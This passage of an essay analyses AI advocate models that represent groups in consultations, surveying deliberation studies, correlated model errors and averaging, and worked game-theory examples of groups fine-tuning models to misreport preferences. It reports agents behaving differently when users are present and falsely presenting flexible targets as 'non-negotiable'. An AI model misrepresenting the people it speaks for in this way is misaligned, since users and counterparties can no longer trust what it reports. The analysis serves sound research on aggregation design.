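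People's complaints were mostly about losing control. One participant thought their agent had been "steamrolled", and another reported having "no agency in the discussion". Participants generally agreed that their agent represented them accurately, and these judgements explained almost none of the gap between being represented and taking part, so inaccuracy doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants with less cooperative agents more strongly preferred being represented to taking part. A union's members might also like a combative model, whether or not it gets them a better deal.

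People also changed their minds more when they took part themselves. Their preferred budgets moved by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, and people represented by an agent still read its discussion. But many defenders of deliberation value it because people reconsider their views when they hear each other's reasons, and members of a union of 200,000 would probably never read the transcript.

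The whole comparison is limited because "taking part" meant talking to four AI agents, not to other people. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried a human discussion in the study.

### Deliberation without the user

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and can propose one of its own.

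The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs. If one statement beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. If no statement does, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority. When someone adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it. There is no final round, so the winner can change at any time.

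When Low and colleagues examined the site, it had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. They first tested whether the agents' opinions were distinctive by measuring how similar in meaning the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, and opinions written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is".

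Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747). Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive either. Both results suggest that the models filled gaps in their information about users with similar default opinions. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. The measure also doesn't show whether any opinion was accurate.

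### Do agents write better group statements?

Low and colleagues then used ten of the site's discussions to compare its procedure with nine other ways of producing a group statement. Two language models acted as judges. A judge read an agent's profile and opinion, then decided whether a statement represented that agent better than a baseline statement, which a single model had written after reading all the opinions. The judges also scored how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for something like draft legislation.

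The site's procedure, in which agents both write and rank the statements, was the most representative of the ten. It beat the baseline in 62% of clear verdicts when GPT-5.4 mini was the judge and 93% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. But its statements were vague. They scored 2.2 and 1.5 for actionability, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for a single model told to be specific.

Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to trade specificity against representation, which makes sense because naming an actor or a deadline gives somebody a reason to object. But the two model judges gave very different results for how much representation the specific statements lost. The statements beat the baseline 26% of the time with GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and 87% with Claude Haiku 4.5, a rate nearly as high as that of the site's own procedure. The size of the trade-off is unknown, because the judges disagreed so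 widely and the study had only ten discussions and no human ratings.

In another of the ten methods, agents also wrote and ranked statements, but each had instructions to start from its own user's viewpoint rather than look for common ground. Those statements beat the baseline only 20% and 37% of the time, so the result can't be credited simply to letting agents write and rank. The instructions, or the weeks over which statements had accumulated on the site, may matter more than who does the writing. If the union's model drafted a rule for all three organisations, it would have to stop arguing the farmers' case while it wrote.

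### Corrections that rarely come

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site recalculates the result immediately. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had revised one. Many of the others had probably never looked at what their agents wrote, though some may have been content with it. The site sends weekly emails to prompt them to look.

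In the few corrections on record, users toned down claims, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting", added considerations their agent had left out, and asked for simpler language. The agents probably overstated claims because their instructions were to open with a clear claim and never hedge. An advocate model that has learned to avoid noncommittal answers, like those of the Flemish parties, could easily overstate its group's views in the same way.

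A correction also updates the agent's memory, which changes what it writes later but not what it has already written in other discussions. The more an agent has written, the more its user would have to find and fix. A union that retrained its model after a mistake would face the same problem with every negotiation the old version had taken part in.

### From prompted individuals to trained groups

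Anthis and colleagues note that their agents could also represent organisations or communities, but neither they nor Low and colleagues tried this. Some of their findings should carry over because they depend on the procedure. A language model that writes the draft will probably give more weight to long messages and late speakers, whether the sender is a group or a person, and whether or not anyone trained the sender. The regulator can address this by setting word limits and having participants speak in random order or simultaneously. Anthis and colleagues also suggest a speaking budget, which would let each agent speak a fixed number of times, when it chooses, but nobody has tested this.

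The sameness of prompted agents is less likely to carry over to advocate models, since training is meant to correct it. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) prompted agents to play Republicans and Democrats debating subjects such as climate change and gun violence, and regularly asked each agent to rate the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10. A third agent's only instruction was "You are an American", so its ratings showed the base model's own leaning. Over the debate, the partisans moved toward that leaning, even when the third agent was absent. Republican agents became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans, whereas people in like-minded groups tend to become more extreme.

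The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on 2,000 answers that an agent with a Republican identity had written. The fine-tuning took under ten minutes on one graphics card. In the debate on racism, the neutral agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters they trained, and to 0.4 when they added preference training. The other agents drifted toward the new leaning instead of the old one.

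This is good evidence that training can move the position a model falls back on, which is what the union needs. It isn't quite a test of advocate models, because all the agents in a debate shared the same fine-tuned model. The experiment therefore can't show how separately trained opponents would affect each other. Training also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge. The version that reached 1.9 fell from 59.0% to 48.6%, although the version with preference training lost only two points.

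Newer models may drift less anyway. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), models ended with their initial option 92–97% of the time, and forcing an opponent to disagree barely changed this. But those models seem to have been defending their own answers. An agent told to argue for a position that its base model doesn't share could drift further. Carro and colleagues also found that models persuaded the judge more often when they defended the side they already favored. If the shared base model prefers referral to doses, a prompted union agent would start at a disadvantage against the patients' association's agent, and training might reduce that disadvantage.

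Training could also make deals harder to reach. Van Mulders and colleagues deliberately rewarded combative answers, and the results on cooperativeness suggest that groups have a reason to do so. But the Policy Writer in the budget discussions always produced a budget, and the broker in the Flemish negotiation always produced an agreement, so a stubborn agent never risked ending up with nothing. If two stubborn models had to reach an agreement themselves, both could refuse the package of a dose and a warning and lose the 5 and 2 points it was worth to them.

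Prompted agents already sometimes present flexible preferences as fixed, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that they were much more likely to do so with a user present. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Hardening preferences in this way was only weakly correlated with getting a better outcome (0.08). If the union's model did this, the patients' association would have no way of knowing which of the union's red lines came from its members and which the model had invented.

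The findings about people apply least to a union. Each participant in the budget study had talked to their own agent minutes earlier, which most union members will never do. But a union can pay someone to check its model's messages, so it should catch more errors than Habermolt's users did. That person would also need the power to decide whether the model can accept a deal, an issue the two studies largely avoided. Anthis and colleagues instructed their agents not to accept or reject a proposal on anyone's behalf, and a Habermolt agent only ranks statements. A model that actually negotiates for a union has to be able to agree to the warning. The union's conference or officers first have to decide what the model may give away and whether they must ratify the deal.

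## Whether several advocates correct the bias of one model

Collecting, combining and checking advocate models takes a lot of work, which the regulator could avoid by giving all forty thousand submissions to one model. The main argument for advocate models has three premises: a single model distorts what some groups want, separately trained models make different mistakes that partly cancel, and the combiner passes on their outputs. The first premise has much better support than the other two.

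### Does one model distort what groups want?

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well language models summarise public opinion. They had 3,000 people in the US write opinions on ten questions about topics such as tariffs and tipping. Five language models then summarised the opinions in batches. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

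To study minority views, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their views differed from those of most Americans. Opinions from writers who said yes got lower scores with all 18 models, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed their lives. In a second test, software picked out opinions with unusual content, regardless of whether the writers considered them unusual. Over all ten questions, these opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, while randomly chosen opinions scored 0.001 lower.

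The gaps are small but very consistent. They are also predictions, and the scoring model's correlation with people's real ratings was only about 0.48 (the best general-purpose model's was about 0.20). A lower score for a rare view isn't necessarily unfair, because a summary that gave each view space in proportion to its popularity would have little room for rare ones. But farmers would be a small part of the forty thousand, so even a proportionate summary could give their views too little space.

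In the latest version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect from the order of the opinions in the two models they checked, although an abstract of the paper on a Stanford University website mentions bias from order. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) did find an effect of order in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, for which they had five models summarise European Parliament debates. The summaries tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. They also represented English speakers more accurately than speakers of other languages, and left-of-centre parties better than the rest.

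A model's errors about a group can be much larger than its errors about the public as a whole. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes a test in which models stood in for US voters. Claude's figure for the whole electorate was never more than 3.1 points off, but its figures for large groups were off by as much as 10.8 points. Running the model again didn't help, since it made the same mistake about the same voter every time.

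The regulator could instead try to correct the single model's bias, but better instructions probably wouldn't be enough. Cunningham and colleagues told the models to give every speaker equal attention, but the biases remained. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing the entire demographic identity in a prompt changed one model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

Changing the procedure had a larger effect. When Cunningham and colleagues had the models summarise each speech separately before combining the summaries, the order bias shrank substantially, but the gaps between languages and parties remained. The first premise therefore holds for single models as people usually run them, but is less certain for a carefully designed system.

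### Do separate models make different mistakes?

Small organisations would probably start from the same cheap base model, and might inherit the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models, agreement was about 8 percentage points higher for pairs with the same base architecture and 7 points higher for pairs from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after adjusting for these similarities.

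Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect, because their errors are often correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.21 for ten judges made by giving each of five small open models two kinds of prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three developers' models, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

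All these tasks have a right answer that is the same for every model. A farmers' model and a patients' model are supposed to disagree, and each one's error is the difference between its answer and what its own group wants. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured something closer to this. It had six models answer 60 survey questions as randomly chosen residents of 12 countries and compared their answers with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Much of the error therefore didn't depend on which model was answering or whom it was supposed to represent.

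A defender of advocate models can reply that these models were only prompted, whereas the union would train its model on farmers' own words. Training can change a model's default position, as Taubenfeld and colleagues showed with their Republican agents. It is less clear whether training makes models' errors more varied. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three base models to judge answers, and the average correlation between the judges' errors fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. But those models were all learning the same task, while farmers and patients would train theirs on different material.

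Shetty and colleagues made a more direct comparison in their health tests, replacing the six fine-tuned community models with six roles, such as health specialists, played by the same base model. Comments from the fine-tuned models had covered 48% of the relevant values. Comments from the base model covered 44% with six roles and 49% with ten. So on health questions, training on political texts added very little variety beyond what a few more prompts could supply.

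### What averaging can remove

Suppose there are *k* models with equal weight. Each model's errors vary from question to question with variance *s*², and the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum has *k* terms of *s*², one for each model, and *k*(*k* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average error:

*s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* = *s*²( *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* ).

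If the errors are independent, *r* is 0 and six models cut the variance to a sixth. If *r* is 0.6, six models leave a variance of 0.67*s*², and a hundred would still leave slightly more than 0.6*s*². The last three rows of the table apply the formula to the measured correlations above.

| Models averaged | Correlation *r* | Variance left | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
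| Six, independent errors | 0 | 0.17*s*² | 6 |
| Six, correlated errors | 0.6 | 0.67*s*² | 1.5 |
| Ten judges from small open models | 0.21 | 0.29*s*² | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 0.71*s*² | 1.4 |
| Three developers' models as forecasters | 0.77 | 0.85*s*² | 1.2 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, show that averaging answers can do little to reduce error in practice. They asked 15 open models to estimate hard-to-know quantities in 529 questions. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased, independent answers would have reduced it by 74–79%. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of identical models, but no mixture did better than the most accurate single model.

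The variance formula also leaves out any bias that shifts all the models in the same direction on average. Suppose the three groups' real positions on a ten-point scale of caution are 2, 8 and 5, which average 5. If the base model makes every advocate one point too cautious, they report 3, 9 and 6, which average 6. Adding more groups with the same base model wouldn't change the one-point error. The regulator also couldn't detect the error by looking for disagreement, because the farmers' and patients' advocates would still be six points apart.

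Zerhoudi found this pattern in the survey data. Disagreement between models was a good sign that an estimate of the difference between two countries was wrong, but a weaker sign that an estimate of a single country's opinion was wrong. Zerhoudi then used real people's answers to measure the average bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut the average error from 19 percentage points to 13. The regulator could similarly have each group ask its members a sample of questions, then check whether all the advocate models err in the same direction.

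A shared bias can also affect the groups unequally. Suppose that, instead of adding a point to every advocate's score, the base model pulls each score a quarter of the way toward its own default of 8. The farmers' 2 becomes 3.5, the civil-liberties group's 5 becomes 5.75, and the patients' 8 stays the same. The average rises from 5 to 5.75, and the farmers are misrepresented the most because they were furthest from the default.

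### Does the combiner pass the views on?

Even if the advocates' errors were independent, the combiner could lose the content of their submissions. A language model that writes the summary does much the same job as the single model it was meant to replace, so the evidence against a single model from DeliberationBank and the European Parliament applies to it too. In Modular Pluralism, only about half the comments left a detectable trace in the final response. Combining three submissions is easier than combining forty thousand, though, and the regulator can check three by hand.

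Discussion can lose information as well. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts about ethical dilemmas and news issues, assigned them opposing stances and let them talk for three rounds. With GPT-4.1, which did worst on the news issues, up to 72% of the most important facts were missing from the last round of messages. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost 28–38% on the news issues. The agents' final stances also stayed close to the base model's leaning. The measure is somewhat harsh, because it counts a fact as lost if an agent stated it in the first round and didn't repeat it, even though a combiner that read the whole transcript could still use it.

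Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the models have corrected each other. In the experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the team's shared error unchanged. If the organisations' models converged on a referral after three rounds, the regulator might mistake this for a compromise when the models had only returned to the base model's default. The chair can also add its own bias, as the untuned broker in the Flemish negotiations apparently did by favouring moderate parties.

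A vote or an average avoids these losses because it uses every model's answer unchanged, but it doesn't distinguish a good answer from a common mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they mostly chose the same wrong option. In the consultation, the union's model might be the only one with accurate information about how far farmhands live from a clinic, and the other two could outvote it.

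The regulator could let advocates object to a draft before it becomes final. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) offers limited support for this. It describes debates over how to allocate resources, in which an agent with egalitarian instructions faced a biased one. The egalitarian agent softened the worst bias in some runs but didn't reliably make the other agent fair. An objection from the union's model would probably work better if it went to a person at the regulator who had to answer it.

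### One better model, several neutral ones or advocates

A regulator that distrusts its single model has simpler options than training advocate models. It could give that model better input, including the union's helpline records and members' judgments, and correct its answers against a sample of real opinions. Zerhoudi's correction worked this way and needed no separately trained models. Spangher and colleagues found that facts from public comments helped GPT-5 match real commenters' claims more often.

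A single model could also be trained to cover more views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way with a newer version of Modular Pluralism and with GPT-5.4 prompted to give several perspectives. The trained model scored 47.2 for coverage, and the other two scored 39.2 each. This test favoured the trained model, which had been trained on the same kind of data, and the perspectives to be covered came from a language model, although people had reviewed them. On a separate benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, the trained model 0.428 and Modular Pluralism 0.389. The trained model beat Modular Pluralism on both tests, but no real community had trained the models in Modular Pluralism's pool.

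Several neutral models could check each other instead. On one set of legal questions, *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) reports 91.9% accuracy for a vote among nine models and 87.2% for the best vote among differently prompted copies of one model. The regulator should choose neutral models that make different mistakes. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a learned combining rule gave more weight to models with independent errors, while a model's accuracy made almost no difference to its weight.

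Neutral models are useful mainly for finding questions that need a person. Of the comparisons between countries that Zerhoudi's data could settle, 63.7% were wrong by more than ten points. Sending the fifth with the most disagreement to people would have reduced this to 54.8% among the rest. A regulator could hardly rely on the remaining estimates when more than half would still be wrong by that much.

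A group may give its own advocate model material that it wouldn't give a regulator, and it has a reason to look for errors that hurt its members. Neither alternative fully provides these two advantages. Debate between opposing models may also bring up points that one model would miss. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) found that courtroom-style debate was no more accurate overall than a single model, but it correctly answered some questions that the single model couldn't, and failed on others.

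These reasons to expect better information and closer checking don't depend on errors cancelling out. If the union has no unusual data and nobody to test its model, the regulator would probably do as well with one carefully designed model.

### A direct comparison

To compare the three arrangements fairly, researchers would need several real groups, a common set of new questions and the same material from each group in every arrangement. In the first, one model would receive all the groups' material. In the second, a panel of neutral models from different developers would each receive all of it, and researchers would combine their answers by vote or average. In the third, each group would train an advocate on its own material. A fourth arrangement would prompt advocates with the same material instead of training them, to show what the training added.

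Members who hadn't supplied any of the material would then rate how well each answer represented their group, without knowing which arrangement had produced it. All the answers should be about the same length, since longer ones tend to cover more values. The researchers should report the result for the worst-represented group as well as the average. They should also have members rate each advocate's answer before the combiner uses it, so they can tell whether a poor result came from the advocates or the combiner.

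Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Anthis and colleagues compared personal agents with a single AI, but trained neither. Shetty and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues compared trained community models with single models, but researchers built the community models, and the main test of coverage counted values from a prepared list. An easier first step would be to repeat Zerhoudi's survey test with models that real groups have fine-tuned on their own members' answers, and see whether the shared part of the error falls below 58%.

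## How a group gains by training its model dishonestly

A fair comparison of these arrangements would require every group to train its model on what its members really want. But because the regulator turns the models' answers into rules, a group can work out which answers would produce the rules it likes and train its model to give those instead. Strategic fine-tuning is training an advocate model to misrepresent the group's preferences in order to change the combined result. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that existing methods of pooling people's preferences for fine-tuning largely assume that nobody does this.

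### Advocacy, error and sabotage

Suppose the regulator asks the union's model what share of borderline medication questions the chatbot should answer with a dose. The members want 70%, but the model answers 100%. This could be an error, if the union trained the model on conference resolutions that are blunter than the members' views. It could be sabotage, if someone who wanted the consultation to collapse tampered with the data. Or the leadership may have known that members wanted 70% and chosen 100% because of how the regulator combines the answers. Only this last case is strategic fine-tuning. An honest advocate would answer 70% and argue for it as hard as possible, leaving the patients' association to make its own case.

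*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions for people who compare pairs of answers to train a model. A strategic participant judges every pair according to a false set of preferences to get a better outcome for itself. Research on sabotage instead assumes an attacker who alters some fraction of the data. The paper also leaves out participants who change individual judgments afterwards, because they may only be correcting mistakes.

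The regulator receives a model and can't see what the group knew or intended. Even people inside the group could disagree about whether some models are honest. For example, 60% of farmers might want doses, and the union's model might present only their view. That is honest if the union always speaks for its majority, but the same model is strategic if the leaders would have preferred to report the split and saw that doing so would lose the count.

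### Averaging two models

Suppose the union and the patients' association have equal weight and the regulator averages their models' answers. The union's members want a dose in 70% of borderline cases, and the association's members want one in 40%. Honest models give an average of 55%. If the union trains its model to answer 100%, the average becomes (100 + 40)/2 = 70%, which is what its members want. The association's best reply is to train its model to answer 0%, which brings the average down to 50%.

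At that point neither group can gain by changing its answer alone. If the union went back to 70% while the association stayed at 0%, the average would fall to 35%. The union therefore stays at 100%, although the resulting average of 50% is further from what its members want than the 55% that two honest answers would have produced. The regulator has also learned almost nothing, because the two models would give the same answers if the members wanted 90% and 10%, or 51% and 49%.

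Adding a moderate group doesn't help much. Suppose the civil-liberties group wants 60% and has the same weight as the others. If the other two models answer 100% and 0%, the civil-liberties group should train its model to answer 80%, since (100 + 0 + 80)/3 = 60. The moderate group therefore also has to misreport its preference to get the result it wants.

If participants all want different points on a scale and the result is the average of their proposals, then in equilibrium, when nobody can gain by changing only their own proposal, all but at most one of them propose an extreme. Renault and Trannoy proved this general result in 2005, and *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes it. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton had already complained that an average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their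 crankiness", as quoted in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of a biography of him.

A group could exploit averaged parameters in a similar way. If the regulator gives each of three adapters a weight of one third, the union can multiply every number in its adapter's contribution by three, and the merged model will contain the union's changes at full strength. TIES, the merging method that keeps only the dominant direction of change, is vulnerable too. In the earlier example, it discarded the association's decrease of 0.06 because the other two groups' increases added up to 0.09. If the association doubled its decrease to 0.12, TIES would keep the decrease and discard the two increases. This trick has limits, because parameter averaging works only if the models stay fairly close to their common base, and a regulator could easily measure the size of an adapter.

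### A game with reward models

Averaging numbers is a crude way to combine preferences, so it's natural to ask whether a more sophisticated procedure would remove the problem. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, analyse one. A provider trains a single model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. Each group *i* reports its number of members *w*ᵢ and a reward model *r*ᵢ. The group's value for a trained model is the average reward of its responses:

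*v*ᵢ = Σ *p*(*x*) *r*ᵢ(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives response *x*. The provider chooses the model that maximises

Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − *D*,

where *D* is a penalty for moving away from the initial model. To stop a group from simply multiplying its rewards by a thousand, the rules require all rewards to be zero or more and fix either the highest reward or the total at 1.

With the penalty that developers usually use, called KL divergence, the best model has a simple form. It multiplies each response's initial probability *p*₀(*x*) by an exponential of the total reward and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

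*p*(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) exp( Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*x*) / λ ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two groups of one member each, two responses that start out equally likely, and λ = 1. Group 1's true rewards are 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second, and group 2's are 0.5 and 1. If both groups are honest, each response has a total reward of 1.5, so both responses stay at 50%. Each group's value is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

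Now group 1 reports rewards of 1 and 0, as if the second response were worthless to it. The totals become 1.5 and 1, so the first response becomes e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as the second, and its probability rises to 62%. Group 1's true expected reward is now 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81, and group 2's is 0.69. The table gives both groups' true expected rewards for each combination of reports, with group 1's first.

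| | Group 2 honest | Group 2 exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 honest | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.69, 0.81 |
| Group 1 exaggerates | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Each group does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. When both exaggerate, they end up where they started because they care equally, but exaggeration does harm when one group cares more than the other. Suppose group 1 is almost indifferent, with true rewards of 1 and 0.9, while group 2's are 0.2 and 1. Honest reports would give the second response a probability of 67%, and the two groups' values would add up to 1.67. If both exaggerate, their reports are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the provider can't tell which group cares more, the probabilities return to 50%, and the total falls to 1.55.

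### When honesty is not the best report

Sun and colleagues prove that when the provider charges nothing, groups almost always have an incentive to train their models dishonestly. They assume that the trained model still gives every response a nonzero probability, and they exclude cases where a group overstates its size.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers groups that place at least some value on every response. If such a group values all responses equally, it loses nothing by reporting honestly. Otherwise, there is a false report that gives it a better result than the truth, whatever the other groups report. When the rules fix the highest reward at 1, the group only has to report a lower value for the response it likes least. Training then moves probability from that response to all the others, which raises the group's average reward.

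A group that already gives its least favourite response a reward of zero can't use this trick. Theorem 4.3 covers that case and is less sweeping, because it gives a condition under which honesty fails. With the KL penalty and the highest reward fixed at 1, the condition comes down to the sign of

*t*(*x*) = ( *r*(*x*) − *r̄* ) / λ,

where *r̄* is the group's average reward from the honestly trained model. The group gains by misreporting if it has any response with a reward strictly between 0 and 1 that isn't exactly equal to *r̄*. It should overstate a response that is better than its average and understate one that is worse. Sun and colleagues argue that the condition will very likely hold in practice.

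Whether a group gains by overstating or understating its reward for a response therefore depends on how well the group is already doing. Suppose the union's true rewards are 1 for a dose, 0.5 for a dose with a warning and 0 for a referral, the association's are 0, 0.5 and 1, and all three responses start out equally likely. If the association has twice the union's weight, an honest union gets an average reward of 0.34. A dose with a warning is worth more to the union than that, so the union should claim to like it as much as a plain dose, which raises its true average reward to 0.37. If the union has twice the weight instead, it gets 0.66 by being honest. A dose with a warning is now worth less than its average, and the union can raise that average to 0.70 by claiming that a dose with a warning is worthless.

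A regulator that looked only for extreme models would miss the first case, where the union's model seems unusually accommodating. To choose the right lie, the union has to know roughly where it stands relative to the other organisations, but in a public consultation it could learn that from their press releases.

### Tests on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues also looked for profitable misreports with real models, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. In one game, group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted funny ones. In the second game, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries that scored well on a general measure of quality. Training a new model for every possible report would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one model for each reward and merged them in different proportions, a method called rewarded soups. The provider then picked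 the best mixture.

They tried two misreports. One multiplied the group's size by a number α, which takes no knowledge of anyone else. The other polarised its preferences, by reporting

β*r*₁ + (1 − β)*r*₂

in place of *r*₁, so any β above 1 subtracts some of what the other group likes. At β = 2, for instance, the report is twice the group's own reward minus the other group's. In both games, raising α or β increased group 1's true value.

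A second set of tests used published scores of existing models to calculate results for three groups, which cared about helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. In the last row of the table, the first two groups instead cared about mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness. The table's scores weight each group by its true size.

| True sizes | Group 1's misreport | Group 1's score, honest → misreport | All groups' total, honest → misreport |
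|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Claims 1.5 times its size | 2.66 → 3.00 | 3.08 → 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Claims 3 times its size | 1.05 → 4.00 | 6.94 → 4.00 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Polarises its preferences (β = 3) | 0.79 → 3.00 | 5.37 → 3.00 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Claims twice its size | 1.03 → 1.60 | 3.01 → 2.71 |

In the first three rows, the total after the misreport equals group 1's own score, so the other two groups got nothing. The drop in the total ranged from 3% in the first row to 44% in the third.

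Small lies sometimes had no effect. In the second row's game, group 1 gained nothing by claiming 1.5 times its true size, and the result changed only when it claimed twice its true size. This is partly because the provider could choose from only a limited set of mixtures. In the theory, the provider can choose any model, and even a slight exaggeration of preferences is predicted to help a little. The sizes of the effects therefore depend on the setup, which also uses humour and harmlessness as stand-ins for what real groups want. Llama-2's age matters less, because the incentive to lie comes from the provider's rule for combining preferences, not from the model's capability.

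### One participant can ruin the result

In Sun and colleagues' game, the groups hand over their reward models directly. Kleine Buening and colleagues study the more usual situation, in which participants compare pairs of answers and the developer infers what each one values. They describe every answer by a list of features and assume a participant's reward is a weighted sum of those features. The developer estimates each participant's weights and chooses the answer with the highest average reward.

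Their Proposition 3.3 shows by example that two existing methods reward misreporting. To apply the example to the consultation, suppose answers are scored on how fully they state the dose and how strongly they warn. Answer A scores ½ on both. Answer B scores ¾ for the dose and 0 for the warning. The union cares only about the dose, and the association cares only about warnings. If both report honestly, A has a total of ½ + ½ = 1 and B has ¾, so the developer chooses A and the union gets ½.

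The union then pretends to hate warnings as much as it likes doses. According to its false report, A is worth ½ − ½ = 0 to the union, and B is still worth ¾. The totals are now ½ for A and ¾ for B, so the developer chooses B. The union's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the association's falls from ½ to 0.

The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is meant to protect the worst-off participant by choosing the answer with the highest minimum reward. Suppose the second participant gives both features a weight of ½. Answer A is then worth ½ to each participant, while B is worth ¾ to the union and ⅜ to the other. If both report honestly, the method selects A because its minimum is higher. If the union pretends to hate warnings, A appears to be worth nothing to it, and the method switches to B to protect the union, even though the union was never worse off than the other participant.

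Proposition 3.4 concerns how bad the result can get. Its example needs a third feature that nobody cares about, such as numbered lists. Suppose ten of the eleven participants each give a modest weight to clear safety advice. Answer A provides this advice and earns a combined reward of 0.990. Answer B provides none, but it is full of numbered lists and mentions the union's helpline, which is worth 0.1 to the union and nothing to anyone else.

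An honest union would lose, since 0.1 is less than 0.990. But if the union claims to care intensely about numbered lists and nothing else, B's apparent reward is 0.995 and B wins. The union gains 0.1, and the true total falls from 0.990 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with a suitable choice of numbers, a participant can push the true total as close to zero as it likes, although its own gain shrinks along with the total.

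This is a worst case. It requires the useless feature to be bundled with something the union wants, and the other ten to report weak preferences in a system that lets one participant report a preference ten times as strong. If the developer scaled everyone's highest reward to 1, as Sun and colleagues do, the ten would easily outvote the union. But a person who barely cared would then count as much as one who cared a great deal.

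Still, this kind of lie would be hard to catch. A regulator might become suspicious if the union's model demanded doses for toddlers. The regulator would have less reason to question a strong preference about formatting, and probably wouldn't know which features of an answer tend to occur together.

A group can exaggerate its preferences even if the developer pools all the comparisons without estimating anyone's weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work that found standard preference training in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every option ranked below it. Under that rule, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. If a dose with a warning were about to beat a plain dose, farmers could help the plain dose by marking the dose with a warning as worse than a bare referral, even though most of them would prefer it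 to the referral.

### Do people and models take the opportunity?

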